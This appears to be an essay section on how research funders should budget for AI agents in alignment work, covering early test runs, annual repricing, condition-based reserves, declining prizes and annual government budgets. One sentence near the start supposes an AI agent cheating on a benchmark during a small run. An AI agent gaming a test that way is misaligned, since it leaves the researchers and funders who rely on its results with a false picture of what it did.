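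Test environments also take time to develop, and small early runs are a cheap way to find their faults. If an agent cheats during a $960 run, researchers can fix the benchmark before they spend $100,000 on a larger run. A funder that waits for cheaper agents before paying for any tests will lose part of the saving while its grantees fix these problems.

A sensible default is to pay for people, tests and secure systems from the start, along with enough agent time to learn what agents can do. The funder can postpone large runs on problems where the agents are already good enough and the results aren't urgent. If agents can't yet do a task at all, the funder loses little by postponing the large run, but somebody should keep trying small ones.

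### Repricing a grant every year

A three-year budget for agents will be wrong by its second year, so the funder and the grantee should agree to revise it annually. They could choose a reference task at the start, such as improving a small model on one alignment failure and passing a held-out test. Each year the grantee would repeat the task with current agents and record the full cost of an accepted result, including experiment compute and human checking. The price per token or per agent-hour is easier to look up, but it could fall while the cost of finished research stayed the same.

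Suppose a grant includes £100,000 a year for work done by AI agents, and an accepted result costs £10,000 in the first year and £4,000 in the second. In the second year, the group could produce 25 results instead of 10. If it has no use for that many, it could produce 10 and move £60,000 to harder problems or to replication. The funder should normally let the group keep the savings within the project. If the funder took them back every year, groups would have little reason to look for cheaper agents or to report finding them.

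Cotra suggests that funders track their spending on AI separately and ask each year whether AI's share of spending is rising in line with what AI can do. A public funder could publish that share for its whole programme. This would also show whether grantees were buying more agents without paying for more checking.

### When to release a reserve

A funder can release money from a reserve based on what AI systems in general can do, rather than on what one team has achieved, as with a staged grant. The funder can therefore hold the reserve before knowing which teams will need it. The conditions for releasing the money should be specific enough that someone outside the funder could tell whether they had been met.

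One condition might be that agents from at least two companies can complete the reference task for less than a stated price. Another might be that the funder has enough reviewers for the extra results. A condition based on Cotra's critical period would require evidence from inside AI companies. Cotra would like these companies to report the share of their code changes that AI systems both write and review. A sharp rise in that share could trigger a decision within, say, two weeks.

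The funder should make most of these choices in advance. Wiblin told Cotra that in a funder's place he could imagine hesitating for a long time, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. With written conditions, officials could at least show that they had followed a plan, though the fear would remain. The funder could also limit the cost of a false alarm by releasing a fifth of the reserve first.

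A reserve also needs an end date. Cheaper agents will always be a few months away, so a funder that looks only at price could wait forever. If nothing has triggered the reserve after two years, the money could go to the next open call.

For example, a funder with £9 million for three years might commit £5 million to people and tests, spend £1 million on agents in the first year and keep £3 million for later. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the £3 million will buy what £39 million buys now. If a surge in demand for computing doubles prices instead, it will buy what £1.5 million buys now. Prices could also rise without a surge in demand, because AI companies' investors may be subsidising current prices, as another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out. A funder that can't tolerate this risk should keep less for later, or sign contracts now that cap later prices.

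### Prizes for results

With a prize, entrants decide when to start. Suppose a funder offers $100,000 for a training method that reaches a set score on a hidden benchmark, and finding one today would cost $130,000 in agent time. A team that cares only about the money will wait. If agents become 13 times cheaper within a year, the same search will then cost $10,000 and many teams will enter. The funder doesn't have to forecast prices, and pays nothing if everyone fails.

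A funder that offers a fixed prize of $100,000 may end up paying it for work that AI has since made possible for $10,000. It could instead reduce the prize over time, for example from $200,000 in the first year to $100,000 in the second and $50,000 in the third. The larger early prize would also reflect the greater value of an early result. The prize shouldn't fall too steeply, because twenty teams may each spend $10,000 when only one can win.

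Prizes work well for problems whose solutions can be tested reliably, such as a proof that a computer can verify or a method that has to work on models hidden from entrants. They are a poor way to fund an overall safety assessment, because entrants would have a financial reason to make a weak argument persuasive. To limit cheating, the funder should allow each team very few submissions.

A prize doesn't pay salaries during the work. Companies and rich universities can afford to enter and lose, but a small non-profit may not. The funder could give selected newcomers a small grant for agent time and let them compete for the prize on the same terms as everyone else. It would still have to pay separately for training and shared infrastructure, since a team trying to win has little reason to provide either.

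### Why annual budgets make waiting difficult

Governments often give departments money for a single financial year, and a department that doesn't spend it may lose it. Officials who hold back £3 million until AI agents get cheaper could therefore end up with no agents. Their finance ministry may also take the unspent money as a sign that they asked for too much, and cut their next budget.

The pressure to spend is strongest near the end of the year, when prepaid API credits are an easy purchase. If the credits are held as a balance in pounds or dollars, the funder still benefits when the supplier cuts its prices, but not when a rival does. A contract for a fixed number of processor hours would be worse, since it would tie the funder to today's price as well as to one supplier.

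Where the rules allow it, a better option is for the government to commit the whole sum to a multi-year programme in the first year and make later payments depend on published conditions. It would then be legally obliged to pay if the conditions were met, and that obligation is harder to cancel than spending that is only forecast. Prizes need a similar commitment because nobody knows in which financial year someone will win.

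Where departments can't make such commitments, a government could pay the reserve into an independent research charity or a similar body that can carry money from one year to the next. Auditors may object to paying out public money long before anyone needs it. The agreement would have to state what the body could buy, who would check that the conditions had been met, and when it had to return any unspent money.
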